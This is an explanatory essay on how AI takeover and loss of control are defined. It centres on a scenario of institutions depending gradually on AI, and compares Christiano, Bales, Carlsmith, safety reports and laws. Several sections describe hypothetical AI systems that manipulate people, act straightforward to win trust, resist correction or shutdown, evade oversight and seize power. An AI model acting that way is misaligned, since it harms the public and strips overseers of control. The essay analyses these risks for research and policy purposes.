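# What counts as an AI takeover when no AI system acts deliberately

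## The question and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to govern the world in place of people. In fiction it is usually a revolt. Researchers have mostly worried about a quieter takeover, by a capable system that gathers power because power helps it pursue its other goals. Both involve a system that acts to gain control, so neither helps much with the possibility that AI systems might come to make most important decisions without any of them having tried to.

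Suppose companies set prices, hire and invest on the advice of AI systems, ministries use such advice to write budgets and regulations, and judges follow it in nearly every judgment. The directors, ministers and judges still sign everything and are free to reject the advice. Some do at first, but firms that reject it lose customers, ministries that reject it make worse forecasts, and after a generation nobody on staff at these institutions can do the work unaided. Throughout, no system has disobeyed an instruction, concealed anything or schemed. Then most people come to dislike where society is going and find that they cannot change course. They would need the same systems to draft and carry out any plan for doing so, and any institution that gave up the systems first would fall behind the others.

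Has AI taken over in this story? One might say yes, because AI systems make nearly all the decisions and people cannot take back the power to make them. One might say no, because nobody took anything, so "takeover" is only a figure of speech. Or one might say that companies, ministries and courts still rule as they did before, with better software. Two people could agree on every fact and still give different answers, which suggests that they disagree about what a takeover is. Published definitions also differ on this.

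Three terms help describe the case without prejudging it. An *agent* is something whose behaviour is well explained by the goals it pursues and the information it acts on. A navigation program that sends a van round a closed road is an agent in a modest sense, but a printed map is not. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, users or humanity want from it. A tutoring program is misaligned if it keeps pupils clicking because its developers measured time on the page when they wanted pupils to learn. *Power-seeking* is acting to gain resources or influence, either for their own sake or to serve other goals. A trading program that copied itself to a second server so that nobody could interrupt its trades would be seeking power.

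The usual worry about AI takeover is that a misaligned system might seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a position paper about systems built with current methods, argues that a neural network could learn to plan towards internally represented goals that are very broad in scope and differ from what its developers intended. According to the paper, such a network could start to seek power once it is in use.

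*Disempowerment* is a large loss of people's power to shape their own lives or the course of society. It can happen without AI, as when a foreign power occupies a country. *Structural dominance* is a state in which AI systems settle most consequential decisions because of how the economy and institutions work, whether or not any system aims at this. The opening case involves structural dominance and disempowerment but, by stipulation, no power-seeking. It may or may not involve misalignment, since the advice may have been excellent throughout.

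### Christiano's two stories

Much of the discussion of such futures goes back to an essay by an alignment researcher, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The stock image of an AI catastrophe has a malicious system surprising its makers and quickly overpowering everybody else. Christiano thought that failure would probably not look like that. By failure he meant failure to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. (He was not predicting it. In the comments he wrote that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.)

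Part I is titled "You get what you measure". Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works. That method doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano lists similar pairs: fewer reported crimes versus less crime, higher reported life satisfaction versus a better life, and wealth on paper versus effective control over resources. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well. At present, people steer society mainly by thinking and talking about the future they want. In Part I, the influence of this process weakens relative to the automated pursuit of measurable goals but does not vanish.

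People try to use the new methods by setting proxies, measures that stand in for what they care about, and over time the proxies diverge from what they care about. Companies deliver profit, eventually by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their gains to affect the world, and advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police forces produce a sense of security, partly by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

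People might notice such failures and fix them. Donald Hobson, a commenter, imagined a system tasked with cutting crime that makes the crime report form longer. Reported crime falls, but people soon see why and patch the system. Christiano grants that this sort of repair works for a while, but claims that it becomes too complex for human reasoning and is handed to systems that again optimise something easy to measure. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the field it works in quite well, but that their work could also be automated, and people would then lose that understanding.

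By the end of Part I, millions of systems pursuing simple goals together oppose large-scale attempts at reform. There is no single moment when humans lose control. People do get richer for a while, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites disagree about whether things are going well, with reasonable arguments on each side. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* connects it to later work on gradual disempowerment by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

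In Part I, things go wrong because decisions are no longer aimed at goals people like, and people can no longer correct this. People's failure to understand how things get done is not enough to explain the problem. Christiano remarked in the same talk that he doesn't understand an Amazon warehouse, but he trusts that somebody is making the decisions in a way that is aimed at goals he likes. He sees nothing inherently bad in a world where only AI systems understand some things.

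Part II concerns what Christiano calls influence-seeking patterns. His examples from ordinary life are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread unless something competes with them or suppresses them. Training an AI system means searching through many *policies* (ways of choosing actions) and keeping those that score well. If the search finds a policy that pursues influence and understands its situation, that policy will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. Christiano later summarized the argument using a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy can reason that it should perform well now to get them, and training may then select it.

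He did not know how often this would happen. One reason for fear is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seeking policies exist, though, they are hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

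For a long time influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. Now and then one fails badly (an automated company disappears with the money), and people fix the small failures. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards people face a set of powerful systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", but he also allows for a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect.

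Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted the turn in Part II. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. All the world's leaders could in principle launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects them to. Wei Dai replied that this kind of thing can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords during the same period. Ngo answered that coordination looks difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries. This seems to be the crux of the disagreement, and the essay doesn't settle it.

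### What the two parts are about

In July 2020 a summary of the essay and its comments renamed Part I "failure by loss of control" and Part II "failure by enemy action".

Several readers objected to the second name because it suggested human enemies who deploy AI for bad ends, which is not what Christiano described. The AI systems also bear no one ill will; people are in the way of what they pursue. One critic preferred Christiano's own term, influence-seeking. The summary's author replied that agency was at the core of Part II, in which people build agents and work alongside them until the agents turn on people. "Enemy" is misleading, but "action" is accurate, because Part II contains an act by which AI systems gain control.

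Pairing the names did more harm than either name alone, because calling Part II the story about agents makes it natural to read Part I as a story about mere tools. Ngo read it that way in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), where "narrow" means limited to a specific domain, and argued that the story fails on its own terms. He asked how one would train a narrow system on whether a certain type of extortion leads to an arrest months later, and how police software would keep surveys from revealing the true extent of police failures. If the software did this by carrying out a deliberate plan despite human objections, it would be a misaligned agent of the familiar sort, and Part I would add no separate danger.

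Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw this distinction. Ngo asked whether the systems in Part I also have a detailed understanding of the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals, and Christiano said yes. He explained that it is people who use trial and error, to pick systems they do not understand, while the systems understand what they are doing. The difference between the parts is that people get what they measure in Part I and do not get even that in Part II. Ngo said that he was much more sympathetic to the argument on this reading. Sam Clarke's short summary of the essay likewise opens with many agentic AI systems spreading through society, before it describes either part.

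The same exchange shows that it is unsettled what counts as an "agent". Ngo gave Facebook's news feed as an example of something that weakly steers the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano thought the feed steers the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards toast. He would say the feed was steering if it chose posts *in order to* increase polarisation in the long run, and he assumed Ngo would then call it an agent.

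Some AI systems can be agents even if none of them acts deliberately to take control. Every captain in a fishing fleet, for example, is an agent with a plan for the season, and together they may empty the sea of fish though none of them plans to. Similarly, an AI system that works hard and cleverly to lower reported crime is an agent whether or not its goals have anything to do with who governs.

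Christiano does not present Part I as a pure example of agents without any grab for control, since its systems manipulate and coerce people and collectively oppose reform. In a later clarification, which a commenter quoted under the essay, he wrote that he counts the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. Carl Shulman complained in the same thread that the essay's wording led readers to think that no robot armies ever seize control. Christiano conceded that Part I is misleading on this point, explaining that it covers the last stretch in which people could still have done something, and that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. Shulman thought the intermediate states were unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who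 had lost the power to repair it would go on to lose nearly everything.

Ngo asked a similar question: why couldn't people in Part I keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones? One answer is that the systems prevent it, which brings power-seeking back in. The other, which Christiano thought fairly likely given a catastrophe, is that people never get organised enough to resist. Only the second answer leads to anything like the opening case, and it is still darker than the opening case, which assumes no manipulation. The essay and its comments offer opinions but very little evidence on the empirical question of whether a world could stay in that condition for long without some system acting to keep it there.

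### What depends on the answer

Estimates of the probability of an AI takeover depend on how the term is defined. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to AI systems seizing power and a separate 15% chance to a structural dominance that people cannot reverse. Asked for the probability of an AI takeover, this forecaster could answer 5% or 20%, depending on the definition. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore appear to disagree by a factor of four, and an average over many forecasters would mix the two quantities in unknown proportions.

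The definition also changes what people watch for. If a takeover requires an AI system that means to take over, it makes sense to test systems for deception, disobedience and attempts to escape oversight. In the opening case, the systems pass every such test, year after year. Someone worried about that case would track things such as how often officials overrule the advice they receive, and whether a ministry could still do its work for a month without it.

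The word "takeover" can also mislead people about who is to blame. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to a similar problem with sorting AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. Calling a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse implies that they set out to do harm, when most of them merely accepted some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Saying that AI took over in the opening case likewise blames the AI systems and lets the people who installed them off lightly. But denying that anything was taken can suggest that nobody did anything wrong, even though developers sold the systems, ministers and directors approved them, and competitors made them hard to refuse.

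## How takeover and loss of control are defined

Published definitions of takeover and loss of control disagree about what has to happen. Some require an AI system to do something, some describe only the outcome, and some count a case only if the AI has the wrong values or if people cannot recover. We can compare them by asking who ends up with control, what act gives it to them, what people lose, whether the AI systems' values matter, and whether the change has to be permanent. The opening case helps show where the definitions differ, because people in it lose a great deal although no AI system tries to make that happen.

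### Takeover

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" to mean AI systems "actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so". This definition requires that AI systems gain power and that people lose it as a result. Bales thinks that most discussions argue that AI systems would gain power but neglect whether people would lose it. By power he means, roughly, anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. An AI system could gain a lot of power in this sense without people losing any, for instance by earning a fortune from drugs that nobody else could have developed. Bales therefore thinks that human disempowerment, of which he distinguishes three forms, needs its own argument.

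Bales sets aside two other possibilities at the start. A group of people might use AI systems to seize power over everyone else, or people might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand and meaningfully shape. He thinks both deserve attention and counts both as disempowerment, but neither is the takeover he discusses. The opening case resembles the second possibility, so in his usage it would be disempowerment without a takeover, though no less serious for that.

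Bales also assumes that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing. He needs this for his argument about what would follow from a takeover, but it isn't part of the definition. A well-meaning system that seized power from a government because it expected to run the country better would still have taken over. Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad, and remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

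Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, counts an AI system as trying to take over the world, or as participating in a takeover, only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring a takeover about. A shipping system that buys ports only to cut delivery times is not trying to take over, even if it ends up owning every port in the world. It would be if it also bought them because it predicted that owning them would help it take over. Carlsmith also assumes that the system believes the attempt has a realistic chance of success, though he says one could relax this assumption.

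Carlsmith's test explains what it means to *try* to take over, but it uses the word "takeover" without defining it, so it doesn't settle whether AI systems could take over without trying. He notes that a takeover could begin with a system that seeks only more resources or better odds of survival, like many people who later become powerful. But he expects that at some point the systems would aim at takeover directly.

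Some readers of his essay used "takeover" more loosely. One commenter described peaceful takeovers, in which AI systems come to own almost all the wealth by lawfully outcompeting people, and thought these much better than violent ones. Another pointed out that *Homo sapiens* largely caused the Neanderthals' extinction without any single violent event. The winning side doesn't need a plan to rule in either example.

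In 2023, Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean an outcome in which the world is governed by AI systems that do not share our values, a definition that mentions no act. Whether the opening case qualifies depends on details the story leaves out. If each ministry's system values only accurate forecasts, then AI has taken over, provided such systems can be said to govern. Suppose instead that every system shares the public's values, but competition keeps countries from changing course, since any that did so alone would fall behind. People would be just as stuck, but this would not be a takeover by Christiano's definition.

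These definitions can't be ranked from narrow to broad, because each may count a future that the other excludes. The kindly coup is a takeover under Bales's definition but not under Christiano's, if the system really does share our values. The world run by forecasting systems that never sought power may be a takeover under Christiano's definition, but it isn't one under Bales's.

### Loss of control

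The term "loss of control" shifts the focus from what AI systems gain to what people lose, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that people can lose control without AI gaining it. The opening case fits more easily under some definitions of loss of control than under definitions of takeover, but much of the research that uses the phrase is about AI systems that resist their overseers.

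The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which a large group of experts assess the science on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more such systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report distinguishes two kinds. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions and stop exercising meaningful oversight, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

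The assessment defines active loss of control by what the AI does, regardless of what any person intended. It includes cases where a system resists interference and ignores later requests, whether someone deliberately built it to do so or it does so against its developers' wishes. Passive loss of control requires no such behaviour from the AI, and it resembles the opening case in almost every detail.

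In the opening case, each ministry's system does what the ministry tells it to do. Such a system could still be operating outside anyone's control if control takes more than obedience. An official may be free to reject a budget but unable to tell a good budget from a bad one, so the freedom is of little use. The description of the passive kind seems to reflect this, since it depends on whether oversight is *meaningful*. Someone who thinks that an obedient system is a controlled system will have trouble seeing why the passive kind counts as loss of control.

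The 2026 edition changed the definition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This fits the opening case, where a ministry can give up its systems, but only with ruinous consequences. However, the edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. A footnote describes the passive kind as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society, and a chapter on human autonomy partly discusses similar scenarios. The edition also lists three conditions for loss of control: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use this ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The systems in the opening case have no such propensity, so the case doesn't meet the listed conditions, even though it could count under the headline definition.

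Neither edition's headline definition requires a disaster. The 2025 edition draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The shift of attention towards active loss of control does not reflect a finding that passive loss of control is unlikely. The 2025 edition noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study".

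*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses nearly the same headline definition but removes the doubt about its scope by stating that loss of control includes "passively ceding control". Following advice for a generation seems to be a way of ceding control, so the opening case would qualify. But the capabilities the document lists for risk assessment include evading oversight, persuading people, seizing money or computing resources, and carrying out cyberattacks. An assessor using that list would learn little about whether ministries could still do their own work.

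In October 2026 an evidence review took nearly the opposite approach. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, look at control from the developer's side, and say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They take their starting point from Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four kinds of control:

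- Under *explicit* control, a system follows direct orders to the letter.
- Under *implicit* control, it reads orders with basic common sense.
- Under *intention-based* control, it works out what people want and does that.
- Under *delegated* control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

The review covers only failures of implicit and intention-based control. It leaves out delegated control, which is probably the closest of the four to the opening case, and passive loss of control in general. Among the failures it covers, Uuk and colleagues concentrate on systems that seek power, because recovery is harder when a system resists correction than when it is merely unpredictable. They acknowledge that their definition allows for loss of control without power-seeking, but leave such cases out of the review.

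The review assessed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, which comes from systems available up to mid-2025, and isn't an estimate of probability. It doesn't apply to the opening case, because none of the eight properties measures how much institutions depend on AI. Readers of a news report that accurately calls the evidence for loss of control weak might therefore be reassured about institutional dependence, which the review didn't examine.

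Whether something counts as a loss of control also depends on *whose* control the definition refers to. Suppose thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, where it does exactly what they ask. The developer can no longer steer it, so this is a loss of control on a literal reading of the developer-centred definition. It is not a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*, because somebody still controls the model. In the opening case, developers and users can steer each system, but the public cannot steer the society that relies on those systems.

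Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions of loss of control in AI with those in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that they vary widely. Some AI definitions implicitly include failures that already happen, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent systems. Apollo Research proposes grading cases as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control.

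### Legal and official wording

Legislators and regulators have mostly placed duties on the developers of particular models, and their definitions suit that purpose.

California's Senate Bill 53 is, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first safety law in the United States for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. The Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its central term is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,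 or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct either is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
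- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The opening case meets almost none of this test's conditions. There is no single incident, since dependence builds up over a generation. No system commits what would be a crime, and none evades anyone. Firms that reject the advice lose customers, and their shares presumably fall, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so if federal agencies lawfully let AI systems make their decisions, any resulting danger would fall outside the definition.

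The Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, and these include "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The Act's definitions don't explain "loss of control". Suppose officials approve an AI-written plan for the power grid that none of them can check, and the resulting blackout kills 60 people. One could argue that they had lost control of the model in the passive sense. But this category of incident refers to control of a *model*, and the model did what the officials asked, so a developer would have a strong argument that there was nothing to report. The category doesn't apply if nobody is hurt, however "loss of control" is interpreted.

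The wording works much better for a model that escapes from its developer, though it has gaps. An escape that hurts nobody is not a reportable loss of control. It may be reportable under another item, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That item applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but does not require this for the definition of catastrophic risk.

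The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers on the EU's AI Act, is less specific about harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its definition, which concerns risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An escaped model that nobody can switch off would qualify even if it had not hurt anyone. The definition requires no single incident or minimum number of deaths, and the humans who lose this ability need not be the developer's staff.

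Whether this covers the opening case depends on what counts as having an ability. Every ministry in the story can switch off its system in the sense that somebody has the authority and knows where the switch is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A town council with the power to close the only bridge into town is in the same position. Some people would say that the council is able to close the bridge but would be foolish to do it, and others that a power nobody could sensibly use is not much of an ability.

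The rest of the European definition supports the narrower reading. It lists sources from which the risk may emerge, including misalignment, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in goals, and power-seeking. The word "may" leaves room for other sources, but those listed are mostly properties or actions of AI systems, and reliance by institutions is not among them. More importantly, the definition refers to the ability to shut down *a model*. The ministry in the opening case could replace any one model with a competitor's next week, but it cannot manage without such models altogether, and the definition does not mention that kind of dependence.

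So the California Act does not cover passive loss of control across a society, and the European Code covers it only if read broadly. This may be reasonable in rules for developers, since no single developer makes a whole economy dependent on AI or could reverse that. But a government could enforce both sets of rules perfectly and still be moving toward the situation in the opening case.

### The definitions compared

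The table applies the five questions to each definition and adds a verdict on the opening case.

| Definition | Who gains control | Act required | What people lose | Do the AI's values matter? | Permanence | Does it cover the opening case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bales | AI systems | Actively seizing power | Power, in any of three forms | No | Not required | No |
| Carlsmith | AI systems | Choosing a plan partly because it would help a takeover | Not specified | No | Not specified | No |
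| Christiano (2023) | AI systems | None | Government of the world | Yes, they must differ from ours | Not specified | Only if the systems govern and do not share our values |
| *International AI Safety Report*, active kind | Nobody need gain it | AI behaviour that undermines control | Control of AI systems | No | No clear path back (2025); extremely costly or impossible to reverse (2026) | No |
| *International AI Safety Report*, passive kind | Nobody need gain it | None by the AI; people delegate | Meaningful oversight | No | As for the active kind | Yes, if control takes more than obedience |
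| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Nobody need gain it | None; passively ceding control is enough | Control of advanced AI systems | No | No clear path back | Probably |
| Uuk and colleagues | Nobody need gain it | None in the definition; power-seeking to be within scope | Developers' ability to predict or steer a system | No | Not required | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody need gain it | None | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Only as one possible source of risk | Not required | Doubtful |
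| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Nobody need gain it | Evading control, or another listed act, in a single incident | Lives, health or property | No | Not required | No |

### What the choice does to estimates

Christiano's rough guesses from 2023 about how AI might turn out show how much can depend on a definition. They are now of historical interest, and even at the time he asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, saying he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

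He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15% was for takeover by systems that people build, including anything that happens before human mental labour is basically obsolete. The other 7% was for cases in which those systems do not take over but build still more capable ones, and a takeover follows later. He gave a 46% probability that humanity somehow irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

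The 24 percentage points between 46% and 22% include outcomes other than structural dominance. Christiano also gave 20% to most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 11% to most people dying because of a takeover, so about 9 of the 24 points are for most people dying in some other way. The remaining 15 points are for every other way of ruining the future, including people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. Some of those futures might involve structural dominance, but a dystopia run by a human dictator would not.

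Christiano's 22% estimate for AI takeover might also include cases of structural dominance, because his definition requires AI systems to govern without sharing our values but doesn't require them to have seized power. He thinks power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent, which suggests that these cases make up a small share of the 22%, but his figures don't separate them.

If "takeover" means only seizure by AI systems with the wrong values, Christiano's beliefs imply a probability of at most 22%. If it also includes structural dominance, and only irreversibly damaged futures count, the probability is between 22% and 37%, because the broader definition can add at most the remaining 15 points.

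A commenter under the same post gave about 24% for takeover, almost the same as Christiano, but only 31% for doom of any kind, with a further 33% left unassigned. The commenter's two figures differ by 7 points, while Christiano's differ by 24. The commenter explained that they were more sceptical of catastrophes without a takeover because the world is robust and derailing it would take active effort. The two would seem to nearly agree if asked only about takeover, but they disagree about how likely things are to go permanently wrong without one, which includes the possibility raised by the opening case.

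Suppose the opening case came true and someone had to judge whether Christiano's guesses were right. To judge the guess about takeover, they would have to decide whether AI systems govern when ministers sign everything, and whether the systems share people's values. To judge the guess about a damaged future, they would have to decide whether people's dislike of where society is going counts as damage, and whether a very expensive change of course counts as an impossible one. Fair-minded judges could disagree on all four questions. They would agree on the date, but the ten-year limit might exclude the case anyway, since the dependence takes a generation to develop.

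To avoid this, each forecasting question would have to cover a single outcome that a judge can observe. One question might be whether, by a given year, investigators have established that AI systems acted to gain power over a national government. Another might be whether any large country still has a finance ministry that can produce a budget without AI. In the opening case, the answer to both questions is no, and a forecaster could give a probability for each without deciding what to call the result.

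## What control is, and how it can be lost without anyone gaining it

To say that AI systems have taken control, or that people have lost it, we need to know what control is. Much of the literature on loss of control never defines it. Political scientists and philosophers have spent longer on the related idea of power, so it makes sense to start there.

### Power over people and power to act

*Power-over* is a relation between two parties. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 formula, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". A bouncer has this kind of power over the people in the queue. *Power-to* is a capacity to act, and it needs no second party. A castaway alone on an island gains power-to by learning to fish. Bales, drawing on the philosopher Peter Morriss, describes it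 as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions.

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes another notion alongside Dahl's, in which controlling the future means being able to narrow the range of outcomes. For example, someone who buys a region's whole wheat harvest has narrowed what its bakers can do, but an observer who looked only for orders and obedience would miss this.

One argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that people will therefore lose power. This argument seems sound only if we confuse power-over with power-to. Bales points out that AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it helps them achieve things, which is a claim about power-to. But only a gain in power-over always means that someone else loses power. The conclusion could still be true, because gaining power-to sometimes reduces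 other people's power-to. For example, a factory that diverts a river can leave farmers downstream unable to grow anything, even though it gives them no orders.

Someone can also hold power without using it. A master who never gives his servant an order could still give one tomorrow, and the philosopher Philip Pettit counts this as power over the servant. Bales follows Pettit and thinks that if AI systems became capable and numerous enough, ran crucial military and economic systems, and used that position to gather wealth and political power, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense without ever telling anyone what to do. He doesn't think it is certain, since AI systems might build institutions that restrained their own members.

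The systems in the opening case may also have some power they don't use. Officials who cannot tell a good budget from a bad one will sign either, so a ministry's system could get them to sign things they would otherwise refuse, though it never does so for its own purposes. Whether an ability counts as power if its holder has no wish to use it depends partly on whether power requires intention, which is a separate dispute.

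### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might disempower people, and they call for different amounts of AI power.

*Domination* is illegitimate power-over. Some power-over is legitimate, and Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the training and assigns positions with the team's consent and for its good. AI systems that forced people to work in mines would be dominating them. They would have to be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that they had no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and acknowledges that it might not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often buy from one another what they could try to seize, because war harms even the winner. People might also ally with some AI systems against others.

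*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, for instance by getting food and shelter and forming friendships. AI systems that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would incapacitate people without giving any orders. Incapacitation doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because the systems need not want anything from people or fear them. But they would need the ability to take nearly all of some vital resource, and a reason to do so. Bales thinks the reason would most plausibly come from *broadly-scoped* goals, which apply over long periods and at large scales. An example is a trading program's goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, as opposed to the goal of advising on one trade in the next minute.

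*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Rule by a human dictator would not count, even if it made everyone else miserable, because a human would still be making those decisions. In one of Bales's examples, people flourish on Earth and keep most of its resources, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and give people no say in it. He allows that some would not call this disempowerment, since people could still build a flourishing civilisation of their own. In a harsher example, AI systems take so many resources that people cannot build a desirable civilisation anywhere. Either outcome would take enormous power. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

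The opening case looks most like disenfranchisement, since people there have food, friends and very little influence. But it contains many useful AI systems and no extremely powerful one. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether this would disempower people. In the opening case, no system seeks power, and the ministries and firms adopted the systems themselves. Bales does mention in a footnote that many systems with narrow goals might cumulatively disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, but he sets this possibility aside because modelling how so many systems interact would take a paper of its own. His conclusion about how much power disempowerment requires therefore doesn't carry over to the opening case.

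### Control as setting and getting goals

Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, because that is impossible, or whether they win an honest lottery, because they can't win reliably. The goal must also not be something that would happen anyway. The sun rises whatever people do, so people don't control sunrise.

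This definition concerns whether people get what they want. Uuk and colleagues instead ask whether developers can predict and steer an AI system. For Chin and his co-authors, that ability matters only as a means for people to get what they want. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook.

Suppose a city council wants every household to be able to buy fresh food at a fair price. It owns no shops, so it depends on grocers, wholesalers, hauliers and *automated buyers*, which are AI systems that decide what each grocer orders, from whom and at what price. Chin and colleagues would call the council an *entity*, meaning something that sets goals, and the whole supply chain is its means of pursuing them. Entities and means can overlap, since the grocers are part of the supply chain and also have goals of their own.

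Chin and colleagues define control relative to a particular goal. An entity is in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and some means available to the entity would reliably achieve it. The council might therefore control whether food arrives but not whether it is fresh. To be in control without qualification, an entity would have to set only plausible goals and use only means that reliably achieve them. Even then it could sometimes fail, since reliable means are not infallible. How reliable the means must be depends on context, so two people could agree on how often the shelves were empty and still disagree about whether the council was in control.

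Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. An entity must be able to set and reset goals. To achieve them, it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough variety in its responses, and parts whose goals fit the whole.

**Setting and resetting goals.** If drought doubles the price of rice, the council needs to be able to switch its goal to potatoes. It loses this ability completely if a network failure stops it from meeting. It loses some of this ability if an impressive demonstration of the automated buyers leads it to promise fresh fish daily in every district, which nobody can deliver. It can also get stuck with old goals if it spent so much on the buyers, and they are so hard to redirect, that it can't afford to change their goals.

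People can also lose control more subtly, by setting goals that are not really their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The assistant might pressure them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override protecting the environment, or the reverse. The paper calls it *situational disempowerment* when someone's perception of reality is distorted or their value judgements and actions are inauthentic, and notes that this can happen without any loss of skill. People can also lose a skill without being disempowered in this sense. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS can still choose a harbour and reach it.

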